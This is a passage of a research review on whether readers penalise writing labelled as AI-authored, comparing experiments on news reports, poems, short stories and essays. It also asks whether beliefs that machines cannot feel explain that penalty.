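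The stated author made no significant difference to nine of eleven ratings, including how clear, interesting and well written the report was. When a human's name was on the report, readers rated it more authentic (5.07 on a seven-point scale, against 4.64 for the algorithm) and more trustworthy (4.96 against 4.69). If the eleven tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the trustworthiness result about a tenth of the time. The authenticity result is much too strong to dismiss as chance.

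Waddell combined ratings of accuracy, authenticity and believability into a credibility index. Reports attributed to an algorithm scored 0.20 points lower on this index, and the gap was about the same for bare figures as for contested political claims.

The notice mattered much more. At most 53% of readers who didn't see it could say afterwards who had written the report, compared with over 97% of those who did. Only readers who saw the notice found the algorithm's report less credible, and among them the gap in authenticity was 0.79 points.

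### Poems

The largest penalty for an AI label on creative writing comes from an experiment that Porter and Machery published in 2024. They chose five little-known poems by famous poets and five that ChatGPT had written in the style of famous poets, and asked 696 Americans to rate all ten on 14 qualities, from 1 to 7. They told one group that professional poets had written every poem, a second that AI had, and a third nothing.

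Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human*. The 230 readers in the third group, who did not know who wrote the poems, gave ChatGPT's poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. Across all ten poems, readers who believed AI was the author gave ratings 0.81 points lower than readers who believed poets were. The label therefore removed most of ChatGPT's 1.12-point advantage. If the two effects simply add, a correctly labelled ChatGPT poem would still score about 0.3 points higher than a correctly labelled human poem.

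Köbis and Mossink found nearly the opposite with GPT-2. Their readers preferred the human poems, and knowing the author made no detectable difference. Porter and Machery think their readers liked ChatGPT's poems because the poems were easier to understand. In a companion experiment, readers guessed who wrote each poem and explained their guesses. They wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's.

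The AI label lowered ratings of all 14 qualities, including rhythm and wit. As with medical advice, it did not mainly affect ratings that have to do with feeling. Readers rated the same poems 0.70 points less original when they thought AI had written them, which is close to the drop in their ratings of overall quality.

Readers who know nothing about the author also give lower ratings to poems that they suspect a machine wrote. In a Czech study, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, people liked AI poems more than human ones on average but gave lower ratings to the poems they believed AI had written. Chen and colleagues analyzed Porter and Machery's experiment and found that each extra point in a reader's rating of a poem was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader would say a human wrote it. Neither result measures a label penalty, because readers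 may have suspected a machine because they already disliked the poem.

### Stories

The penalty looks smaller for fiction. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two cheerful stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's model Claude. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 when the story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", 4.52 when it was credited to Claude, and 4.37 when no author was named. None of the differences was statistically significant.

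The gap of 0.20 points between J. Taylor and Claude is 0.14 standard deviations. But with about 80 readers in each of those groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations. The penalty for an AI label on a short story might be zero, or nearly as large as it was for the poems.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used a book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways. In Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a man quarrels with another passenger on a bus and later gets advice about his coat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain account of the same events in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people each saw five pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's:

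| What readers saw | GPT-4's passage chosen |
|---|---|
| No authors | 55.3% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the last two rows. That difference combines the drop when GPT-4's passage has an AI label with the gain when the label moves to Queneau's. Correct labels lowered GPT-4's result by 7.5 points compared with showing no authors.

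The result gives some reason to doubt that people resist machines on creative work because it is emotional. Queneau's exercises are mostly jokes about form, and retelling a quarrel on a bus as a sonnet or in Cockney takes skill and wit but hardly any deep feeling. Readers still preferred whichever passage seemed to be written by a human.

One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule readers could check, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 readers chose GPT-4's version, compared with 6 of 33 readers who thought a human had written it. These samples are too small to establish much, but the results fit the idea that a label matters less when readers have a clearer way to judge.

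Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 language models, which showed a bias of 34.3 points, more than twice that of the human readers. The researchers suggest that the models learned a prejudice against machine creativity from their training. The models also tended to change their reasons to suit the label. In the science fiction exercise, one model praised Queneau's invented words when the labels were correct and called the same words excessive when the labels were swapped. Human readers might do the same, but the researchers did not ask them for reasons.

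### Ratings against money

In all these experiments, readers gave up nothing by rating a text low. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, also measured what people would give up to finish a story. In December 2024, they had 654 Americans read about an acclaimed author, Jason Brown, and then start a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style. They told half the participants that ChatGPT was the author and let the rest assume it was Brown.

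Abel and Johnson stopped the story partway through and asked people how much of a 50-cent bonus they would pay to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to read it. They then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that price paid it, rather than their own offer, and read the ending. Under this rule, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them.

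Believing that ChatGPT was the author lowered people's assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. They marked it down most for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Yet they offered almost as much to finish it:

| Measure | Drop when readers thought AI was the author |
|---|---|
| Money offered | 1.1% (0.2 cents) |
| Working time offered | 1.7% (0.04 minutes) |
| Time spent reading | About 2% |

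None of these drops was statistically significant, and Abel and Johnson could rule out a fall of more than 0.18 standard deviations in how much people would pay or work. So the label affected ratings more than willingness to pay.

People's stated preferences were also a poor guide to what they offered to pay. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing. Those people rated the story half a standard deviation lower when they thought AI had written it, but the label did not significantly change how much they offered for the ending.

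The experiment may understate how much authorship matters to buyers. Someone who has read half a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, but a bookshop customer can avoid an AI novel before getting curious. The stakes were also only a few cents, and nobody else could see the choice. Abel and Johnson acknowledge the problems of curiosity and privacy, and note that reading time, which people controlled from the start, hardly changed.

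The story's subject is another complication, because the label seems to have changed what readers expected to happen. Readers who believed AI wrote the story were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his own writing. A label may therefore change how people interpret a text as well as how much they like it, especially when the text is about AI.

The news experiments have no equivalent measure. Altay and Gilardi asked people whether they would share a headline, but the answers are stated preferences. So these studies don't show whether people would pay less for AI news than for AI fiction.

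### Essays and stories in one experiment

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest comparison between kinds of writing. The researchers collected 206 argumentative essays, on subjects such as whether to tax junk food, and 201 short stories. Some writers worked alone, some wrote a draft and had ChatGPT polish it, and others had ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of the texts from 1 to 5 stars, and about half of them learned how the texts had been written.

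Learning that ChatGPT had written the draft significantly lowered ratings of both essays and stories. Li and colleagues report the size of the drop for several groups of raters:

| Raters | Drop for essays, in stars | Drop for stories, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| More confident in their own writing | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Less confident in their own writing | 0.23 | Not significant |
| Less familiar with ChatGPT | 0.39 | 0.28 |

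In these groups, the AI label lowered ratings of stories slightly less than ratings of essays about junk food, whereas it should have lowered them more if emotional work attracts the larger penalty. But the groups overlap, and the differences between essays and stories are well within the margin of error. Among the more confident raters, the figures are compatible with a penalty for stories anywhere from about 0.3 stars smaller to about 0.2 stars larger than the penalty for essays.

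Essays also lost more than stories in the rankings. When raters knew how the texts had been written, ChatGPT's drafts made up a smaller share of the highest-rated essays, but the ranking of stories hardly changed. Li and colleagues' explanation does not involve emotion. They suggest that ChatGPT is good at structuring arguments logically, and that raters stop crediting the writer for that structure once they know where it came from.

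One result does suggest a larger penalty on stories than on essays. In Li and colleagues' study, learning that ChatGPT had only polished the text significantly lowered ratings of stories but not of essays. People may want the wording of a story to be the author's own and care less about the wording of an argument. But Li and colleagues do not report testing whether the two effects differ, and an effect that reaches significance can be only slightly larger than one that doesn't.

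Readers did not give noticeably higher ratings when they learned that a writer had worked alone. This suggests that, in this experiment, the AI label lowered ratings, contrary to Morewedge's argument that much algorithm aversion is a preference for humans. But the writers were anonymous online workers, and a famous name might have raised the ratings.

An argumentative essay is not a news report. It defends an opinion, so its quality is nearly as open to interpretation as a story's. For that reason, the experiment says little about whether objective writing escapes the penalty, but it is a better test of emotion than a comparison of poems with weather reports. Both kinds of text are subjective, and only the stories would normally be expected to move anyone. (The writers chose whether to use ChatGPT, but this does not affect the penalty, because both groups of raters judged texts from the same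 pool.)

### The penalties on a common scale

To compare experiments that used different scales, we can divide each penalty by the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings. A scale from 1 to 7 spans 6 points, so a drop of 0.6 is 10% of the scale. Where the published figures allow, we can also divide the penalty by the standard deviation, as in the meta-analyses of algorithm aversion. In the table, a minus sign means that the text got higher ratings with the AI label.

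| Text and rating | Share of the scale | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and finance reports, credibility | 3% | 0.15 |
| Weather and finance reports, how well written | −1% | −0.04 |
| Headlines, accuracy and sharing | 3% | Not available |
| Argumentative essays, quality (confident raters) | 8% | Not available |
| Short stories, quality (confident raters) | 7% | Not available |
| Stories of 200 words, overall | 3% | 0.14 |
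| Half-read story about a professor, overall | Not available | 0.28 |
| Poems, quality | 14% | 0.51 |

The penalty for an AI label was over three times as large for the poems as for the weather and finance reports, as we would expect if the label hurt emotional writing more. But the penalty for the 200-word stories was no larger than for the reports. So the table does not show a general gap between creative writing and news, and the evidence for one depends heavily on a single experiment with ten poems.

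The human author's reputation could explain some of the pattern. The penalty for the AI label was about 0.15 standard deviations compared with J. Taylor or Blake Campbell, names unfamiliar to readers, 0.28 compared with an acclaimed short story writer, and 0.51 compared with professional poets. Across many tasks, Zehnle and colleagues similarly found aversion mainly when the human alternative was an expert. An experiment could test this by attributing the same poem to a famous poet, an unknown amateur or an AI. If the penalty compared with the amateur were only about 0.15, reputation would be a better explanation than genre.

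Readers of the poems were also less likely to miss the label. Porter and Machery told them outright who the author was, while half of Waddell's participants saw only a byline, which many forgot. The byline alone had almost no effect on credibility, so the overall penalty of 0.20 points must come almost entirely from the other half. Their penalty would be about 0.40 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, which is still smaller than the penalty for the poems. But their penalty for authenticity was 0.52 standard deviations, about the same as the penalty for the quality of the poems.

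The size of the penalty therefore depends at least as much on what people were asked to rate as on the kind of text they read. The AI label did not lower ratings of how well written the news reports were, and that question comes closest to measuring literary quality. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the label hurts poems more than news. But low expectations of machine poets could also explain the difference, since a weather report only needs to be clear, and readers may see no reason why a machine would fail at that.

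The experiments also took place at different times. Porter and Machery's poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, and the 200-word stories came from a newer model in May 2025. Readers may have come to expect more of AI in between, so the smaller penalty for stories could reflect the date rather than the genre.

These news reports also don't represent journalism as a whole, because most are the least emotional kind. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, which reports two German surveys, notes that experiments on automated news have mainly used topics full of numbers, such as weather forecasts, earthquakes and company finances, which leave little room for interpretation or style.

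## Does more emotional writing suffer a larger penalty?

A more direct test than comparing poems with weather reports is to vary how emotional a piece of creative writing is and check whether the AI label brings a larger penalty for the more emotional versions. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, report this test and several related ones across sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data.

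Each participant read one short text and rated it. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that the author was "a participant in a prior study" or, in the first experiment, a poet. ChatGPT actually wrote the texts in every experiment but the last.

The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That is a third of a point for a text that would otherwise score 5.3 out of 7. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, puts the average drop at 0.24 standard deviations and reports a significant penalty in 14 of the 16 experiments.

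That effect is small, but larger than the penalty of about 0.15 for an AI label compared with the unfamiliar names J. Taylor and Blake Campbell. Most of these experiments didn't name the human author, so the penalty can't depend entirely on the human author's reputation.

Todasco and Cesare found no significant penalty for their 200-word stories, partly because they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a penalty of average size (0.24 standard deviations).

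Dolan (2026) points out in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the sixteen experiments ended in June 2024 and that the participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be fairly tech-savvy. Attitudes may have changed since then. But a change in the average penalty would not by itself show whether emotional texts receive a larger penalty than others.

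### An early result that fitted the idea

In early 2023, the evidence seemed to favour an explanation based on emotion. In a pilot reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), 1,383 Americans read a factual or fictional story about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. Telling readers that ChatGPT had written the story did not significantly change their ratings of its quality, its creativity or their enjoyment of it, whether it was fact or fiction.

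The researchers then gave 1,342 people a poem about impermanence, regret or memory. This time, the AI label lowered all three ratings, by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. Each poem came in a first-person and a third-person version that were otherwise almost identical. The label reduced enjoyment of the first-person poems by 0.41 points, but of the third-person poems by only 0.04.

Raj and colleagues took this to mean that people may react badly when a machine's writing seems distinctly human. They compared this reaction to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about a robot that looks almost like a person. They also found signs that the penalty for first-person poems was larger among women and smaller among people who knew AI tools well, but their later experiments did not consistently support either pattern.

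To check the result, they repeated the comparison with 2,753 people and short stories written by GPT-4. Unlike in the pilot, the label lowered ratings of stories too. It reduced enjoyment by 0.43 points for first-person stories and 0.24 for third-person stories, but the difference between the two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The penalties for creativity and quality were almost the same for both kinds of story.

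Raj and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the texts were of a different kind, the model was better, or the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off. But the two experiments gave fairly similar results for enjoyment. Pooling them suggests that the penalty is about 0.24 points larger for first-person texts than for third-person ones (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.42).

Readers who thought a human had written the text enjoyed the first-person version 0.31 points more than the third-person version in both experiments. With the AI label, that advantage shrank to 0.12 points for the stories and disappeared for the poems. Self-expression probably explains this result better than emotion does, because changing "she" to "I" does not make a poem about regret much sadder. Readers may take "I" as a confession only if they believe a person wrote the text.

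### Positive, negative and neutral texts

In the most direct test of emotion, 2,755 participants each read one of six texts. The texts were a poem and a piece of prose on each of three topics, one emotionally neutral, one positive and one negative.

Raj and colleagues analysed the ratings with a regression, a method that here starts from one kind of text and estimates how much each feature changes the result. The starting point was neutral prose. For enjoyment, the estimated effect of the AI label in points was:

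−0.271 + 0.043 (if positive) + 0.157 (if negative) − 0.172 (if a poem)

So the label cost neutral prose 0.27 points of enjoyment and negative prose 0.27 − 0.16 = 0.11 points. A negative poem lost a further 0.17 points, or about 0.29 in total before rounding. The same calculation for all six texts and all three ratings gives these penalties:

| Text | Enjoyment | Quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
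| Neutral prose | 0.27 | None | 0.08 |
| Positive prose | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Negative prose | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Neutral poem | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Positive poem | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Negative poem | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Compared with a neutral topic, a negative one reduced the penalty on enjoyment ratings by 0.16 points but increased the penalty on quality ratings by 0.23. Neither change was significant at the 5% level, although the one for quality came close (p = 0.053).

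Enjoyment is an awkward measure for sad texts. Among readers who thought a human was the author, negative prose scored 0.28 points higher than neutral prose for quality but 0.30 points lower for enjoyment. If quality is the fairer measure, the experiment gives some support to the idea that emotional texts suffer a larger penalty. In a rough calculation that combines the positive and negative texts into one emotional group, their quality ratings fell 0.21 points more than those of neutral texts, which would be just significant (p = 0.04). But with three ratings to choose from, one such result is weak evidence, especially when the result for enjoyment was in the opposite direction.

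The choice of texts is a bigger problem because each emotion had only one topic. Any difference in the penalty for the negative texts may therefore be due to their subject rather than their mood. The researchers also didn't ask these participants how emotional they found the texts.

The AI label's effect varied more consistently with whether a text was a poem than with how emotional it was. The label lowered all three ratings about twice as much for poems as for prose. Average enjoyment, for example, fell by 0.38 points for poems and 0.20 for prose. None of these differences between poems and prose was significant, but all three were in the direction we would expect from Köbis and Mossink's suggestion. Even for poems, the ratings fell by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 in Porter and Machery's experiment.

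### People, animals, aliens and robots

Raj and colleagues next varied the characters, expecting readers to penalise machine-written stories more when the characters were human. In one experiment, 2,739 people read a story about humans, animals or aliens. Readers tend to treat non-human characters as people, so the researchers revised the stories for another experiment with 3,510 people. They also added robots.

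The table shows how many points each kind of story lost because of the AI label:

| Characters | Creativity, first experiment | Creativity, second experiment | Enjoyment, first experiment | Enjoyment, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Animals | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Aliens | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Robots | Not tested | 0.39 | Not tested | 0.06 |

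In the first experiment, the penalty to creativity and enjoyment ratings was significantly smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about humans, as predicted. In the second, the creativity penalty was larger for alien stories than for human stories, but not significantly. The penalties to creativity and quality ratings were significantly larger for animal stories than for human stories, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

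The second experiment also tests emotion, and in one respect does so better than the experiment with positive and negative topics, because the researchers measured how strongly readers responded. Among people who thought a human was the author, the response was about 1 point weaker for stories about animals and robots than for stories about humans, and 1.6 points weaker for stories about aliens. The AI label lowered creativity ratings least for the stories about humans, and it lowered their quality ratings by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.57 for the animal stories. If readers penalised AI more on moving texts, the stories about humans should have lost the most.

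The enjoyment results are closer to the prediction, since the AI label lowered ratings less for stories about aliens and robots than for stories about humans. But the alien stories were also much less popular to begin with. Among readers who thought a human had written them, the stories about humans scored 4.98 and those about aliens 3.31, even though pre-tests had suggested that all the versions were about equally enjoyable. The label may have less effect on a story that people already dislike.

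The five experiments on content contain 30 comparisons of this kind, counting each rating separately. Five of the comparisons were significant, more than the one or two expected by chance if the comparisons were independent, but two of those five went against the prediction. Raj and colleagues reasonably concluded that they had found no consistent effect of content, and turned to the setting in which people judge a text.

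### Judging a story as art

Longoni and Cian found that people trust AI less on sensory qualities than on practical ones, so Raj and colleagues asked whether readers would judge a machine's story less harshly if they focused less on its artistry. They had 3,590 participants judge a piece of prose, some by its artistry and the others by its objective quality and coherence. Everyone then rated how appealing it was.

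The AI label lowered the average rating from 5.68 to 5.28 among people judging artistry and from 5.79 to 5.34 among people judging objective quality. The penalties of 0.40 and 0.45 points did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

This result is precise, but the instructions may not have changed much about how people read. Judging artistry instead of objective quality lowered ratings by only about 0.1 points. Both groups were also still reading a story, and a love story is still emotional when readers are asked to check its coherence.

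### Human writers who use AI

People might object less to AI if a human could still do the emotional part of the writing. In their last three experiments, Raj and colleagues therefore told some readers that a person had used AI to write the story. In two of the experiments, ChatGPT had written the stories. In the third, the researchers used five winners of a short-story competition run by *Writer's Digest* between 2018 and 2022. The average ratings of appeal were:

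| Stated author | ChatGPT's stories (856 people) | ChatGPT's stories (665 people) | Prize-winning stories (1,572 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 5.80 | 5.76 | 4.94 |
| A person using AI | 5.43 | 5.32 | 4.64 |
| AI | 5.39 | 5.44 | 4.58 |

Readers penalised stories labelled as written by a person using AI about as much as stories labelled as written by AI alone. Each label lowered ratings by 0.39 points, after adjusting for which prize-winning story the reader had read.

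We might have expected a human co-author to reduce the penalty, since a person who writes with AI still has feelings to put into the story. But readers couldn't tell from the label what the person had contributed. Some may have pictured a novelist asking for help with a sentence, and others someone typing a one-line request. A clearer label might have helped, as it did with Altay and Gilardi's headlines.

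The AI label lowered ratings of the prize-winning stories even though people had written them and judges had chosen them. The penalty therefore can't come only from readers noticing flaws in machine writing once a label prompts them to look. But the label's effect was small compared with the differences between the stories. The most popular winner scored about 2.6 points higher than the least popular, a gap more than six times the size of the label penalty.

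The remaining seven experiments tried to change readers' beliefs about AI or tested whether the label gave them mixed feelings. Readers liked the text less, but the researchers did not detect an increase in mixed feelings.

### What the results can rule out

Raj told Dolan that the team had repeatedly tried and failed to "break" the effect. Those failures show that the penalty is persistent, but not that it is the same size for every text. A difference between two penalties is harder to measure than either penalty alone, because random variation affects both.

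The 95% confidence intervals show how large a difference each experiment could have missed. In this table, a positive number means that the first kind of text or instruction led to a larger penalty:

| Comparison | Estimated extra penalty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or neutral topic, enjoyment | −0.16 | −0.46 to 0.14 |
| Negative or neutral topic, quality | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.47 |
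| Poem or prose, enjoyment | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.42 |
| First-person or third-person story, enjoyment | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.40 |
| Judging artistry or objective quality, appeal | −0.05 | −0.22 to 0.12 |

The comparison of artistry with objective quality rules out most differences large enough to matter. Judging a story as art probably increases the penalty by no more than 0.12 points, if at all, which is about a quarter of the penalty when readers judge objective quality. The figures for negative topics also make it unlikely that the penalty to enjoyment is much larger for sad texts than for neutral ones.

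The comparison of poems with prose rules out much less. The extra penalty for poems has a standard error of 0.12 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no extra penalty to one of about 0.4. The average loss of enjoyment across all six texts was only 0.29 points. If the label reduces enjoyment twice as much for poems as for prose, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

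So "no significant difference" doesn't show that readers treat poems and prose alike. But the experiments are evidence against a strong tendency to penalise machines more for more emotional writing, because the more moving stories were not penalised more on most ratings.

Even much larger experiments of this kind would leave part of Köbis and Mossink's suggestion untested, because it is about how people see the activity of writing, whereas Raj and colleagues varied the content. A reader who thinks all poetry takes feeling, even a poem about a neutral subject, might penalise a neutral poem as heavily as a sad one.

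If that is how readers think, the penalty should be smaller for writing they don't see as emotional work. The sixteen experiments can't test this because they used only creative texts. The pilot included factual stories, but the label had no detectable effect on either the factual or the fictional ones, so there was no penalty to compare between them.

A researcher could test whether seeing poetry as emotional work affects the penalty by changing how people see the activity, as Waytz and Norton tried to do with jobs, while keeping the text the same. Before reading the poem about a grandmother's kitchen, some people would learn that poems like it depend mainly on metre and word choice, and others that they depend mainly on feeling. If the AI label led to a larger penalty in the second group, the belief would matter even when the emotion in the poem stayed the same.

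## Is it because people think machines cannot feel?

Readers could mark down all machine-written poems and stories, sad or cheerful, because they believe machines cannot feel. That belief would then help explain the label penalty, even though Raj and colleagues found no consistent sign that the penalty depends on the emotion in a text. In a handbook chapter, *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues list machines' apparent lack of emotion among five explanations for algorithm aversion. The others include people's expectation that machines be perfect and the difficulty of seeing how machines work.

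The most direct way to test this idea is to make a machine seem more capable of feeling and see whether people object to it less. Researchers have tried this with robots, stock forecasts and short stories. It seemed to reduce objections to the robots and the forecasts, but not to the stories.

### What kind of mind people think a robot has

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) drew the distinction between agency and experience in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, which reports online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 pairs of characters. The 2,040 participants completed 2,399 surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character it would be more painful to harm.

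Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. When respondents thought a character could feel hunger, they also tended to think it could feel fear and pain. The researchers called this dimension experience. The other dimension, agency, included self-control, memory and planning. Respondents thought a baby had a lot of experience and little agency, while God had a lot of agency and little experience, according to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). Messingschlager and Appel note that respondents gave the robot very little experience and less agency than an adult human.

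Kismet was an unusual machine. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), respondents read that it picks up people's social signals and replies with facial expressions, posture and babbling. Reading about these displays of emotion did not convince them that the robot felt much, so a language model's sad poems may not convince readers either.

In the survey, recognising how others feel correlated more strongly with agency (0.83) than with experience (0.54). People may therefore accept that a machine can recognise grief while doubting that it can grieve. But the two dimensions overlap. Consciousness and thought each correlate almost equally with both, so someone who says that a machine has no feelings may mean that it has no mind at all.

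A small survey complicates Castelo and colleagues' claim that people think machines share humans' logic but lack emotion. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) asked 28 people how well words for thinking and for feeling describe typical humans and computers. Respondents rated computers lower than humans on both, by about the same amount.

### Two objections to an author that cannot feel

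A reader who believes machines cannot feel might dislike the idea of a machine writing a poem about a grandmother's kitchen for at least two reasons. She may expect the poem to be bad because a machine has never missed anyone. Or she may find it wrong or unsettling for a machine to write about loss, even if the poem is good.

To study what makes machines unsettling, Gray and Wegner gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer. The computer was either just more powerful than a normal one, able to plan ahead and control itself, or able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 1.22 for the computer that was just more powerful, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one with feelings.

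In a similar experiment with 44 people, the reaction to a human was the opposite. A man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear made people more uneasy (2.88) than a normal man (1.88) or a man who could not plan (1.98).

So people seem to find it unsettling when a machine feels or a human doesn't. A machine's lack of feeling seems not to unsettle them, because they expect it. If unease explains the dislike of machine poetry, it is probably because a poem about loss suggests a feeling that readers think no machine should have. Gray and Wegner thought a chatbot that conveys emotions might unsettle people in this way, but they left open whether people would get used to such machines.

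The objection could also be moral. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people's moral judgments about an AI are linked to how much they think it can feel. A reader may think it dishonest for a machine to write as if it had suffered.

Readers with these different objections should react differently when a machine seems more capable of feeling. A reader who expected a bad poem should expect a better one, and a reader who thought the poem dishonest should be less offended. But a reader who finds machines with feelings unsettling should dislike the poem more. If an experiment includes readers of both kinds, their reactions could cancel out and leave the average penalty unchanged.

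### Emotional robots and artistic algorithms

In Waytz and Norton's fourth experiment, 153 people saw two robot faces. One was baby-faced, with wide eyes and a small chin, and the other had more mature, masculine features. Most people (62%) thought the baby-faced robot was more capable of feeling, and 59% said they would be more comfortable with it replacing humans in jobs such as therapist, social worker or preschool teacher. Of another 142 people asked about jobs such as data analyst or engineer, 63% preferred the robot with mature features.

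The fifth experiment used two robots from an earlier study by Gray and Wegner, in which people had found one both more emotional and more unsettling than the other. Of Waytz and Norton's 167 participants, 86% preferred the emotional robot for emotional jobs and 71% preferred the other for analytical ones. Yet 57% found the emotional robot creepier, including 51% of those who had chosen it for emotional jobs. So a machine that seems to have feelings can unsettle people who still prefer it for emotional jobs.

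Neither experiment shows that an emotional appearance reduces aversion, because participants could not choose a human. A participant who thought no robot should teach in a preschool still had to pick one. Waytz and Norton acknowledge that choosing a particular robot may not reflect people's general attitude to replacing humans. Participants may also have preferred the baby-faced robot for reasons other than its apparent ability to feel, such as it being less likely to frighten children.

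Castelo and colleagues provide better evidence that changing people's beliefs can remove aversion. In their stock-index experiment, they described the forecast as a matter of either numbers or intuition, and they also had some participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. In the comparison group, people relied on the algorithm much less when the task seemed subjective (0.22 on the researchers' measure) than when it seemed objective (0.41). Among those who had read about algorithms' abilities, the description of the task no longer mattered (0.36 and 0.40).

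This result is hard to apply to poetry because the researchers treated making art as proof of humanlike emotional ability. A reader who thinks poetry requires feeling can accept that a machine produces poems that sound good and still deny that it has that ability.

The reading material could also have worked without convincing anyone that algorithms feel. Gray, Gray and Wegner's respondents associated understanding emotions more with agency than with experience, so participants may have concluded only that algorithms were more capable than they had thought. That is enough reason to rely on a forecast, because an investor cares whether it is right, not whether it is sincere. The experiment suggests that people will rely on a machine more once they expect it to do a subjective task well, but it didn't test whether they would stop finding its work dishonest or unsettling.

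### An article about AI's emotional abilities

Raj and colleagues tried a similar approach with short stories. They gave 1,526 people a story with either an AI or a human label. Before the story, some people read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. Others read about its thinking abilities or about quantum computing, and a fourth group went straight to the story. The table shows how much the AI label lowered the story's appeal in each group:

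| Article before the story | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|
| AI's emotional abilities | 0.43 |
| AI's thinking abilities | 0.48 |
| Quantum computing | 0.33 |
| None | 0.21 |

If people disliked the AI's story because they thought AI lacked emotional abilities, reading the article about those abilities should have reduced the penalty. Instead, the penalty was 0.11 points larger than after the article on quantum computing, a difference well within the margin of error (95% confidence interval from 0.27 points smaller to 0.49 points larger).

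However, the article barely changed what people believed in the experiment, although it had made AI seem more emotionally capable in a pre-test. People who thought AI had written the story rated AI's emotional abilities only 0.25 points higher after this article than after the one on quantum computing. Compared with the other two groups, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

Such a small change in belief could not have changed the penalty much. In the researchers' next experiment, appeal was 0.47 points higher for each extra point of emotional ability that readers saw in an author. At that rate, the article should have reduced the penalty by about 0.25 × 0.47 = 0.12 points, and the experiment had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a change that small. Its failure to detect one is therefore very weak evidence against the idea that beliefs about feeling cause the penalty.

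### An AI with a name and a face

In four further experiments, Raj and colleagues made the author seem more like a person. They gave some authors, whether human or AI, a name and a gender, and in the last three experiments they added a picture and more humanlike language. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by these amounts:

| Details added | Penalty without the details | Penalty with the details |
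|---|---|---|
| Name and gender (about 900 people) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Name, gender and picture (864 people) | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Same again (909 people) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Same, with more humanlike language (908 people) | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Giving the author a name and a picture significantly increased the penalty in one experiment, but made no significant difference in two attempts to replicate it. In the experiment where the penalty grew, most of the increase came from the human's stories, which gained 0.34 points of appeal, while the AI's lost 0.17. People in that experiment could also give up a 10-cent bonus to read another story, and neither the AI label nor the details about the author significantly affected whether they did.

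The pooled results of the four experiments suggest that the details increase the penalty by about 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.32). Making an AI seem more like a person is therefore unlikely to reduce the penalty noticeably.

But giving the AI a name and a gender did not make it seem more capable of feeling. In the first of these experiments, readers rated its emotional abilities 0.12 points lower with these details than without them. They also rated the AI as eerier than the human author by 0.55 points with the details, compared with 0.21 points without them. Gray and Wegner linked such unease to the impression that a machine can feel. That impression was no stronger here, so readers may have reacted to something else, such as a machine pretending to be a person.

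These experiments therefore tested whether people prefer an AI that resembles a person, not whether they prefer one that has feelings. A reader can know that a program has a woman's name and a friendly face without believing that it has ever felt sad.

### Do people who see less feeling in an author like the work less?

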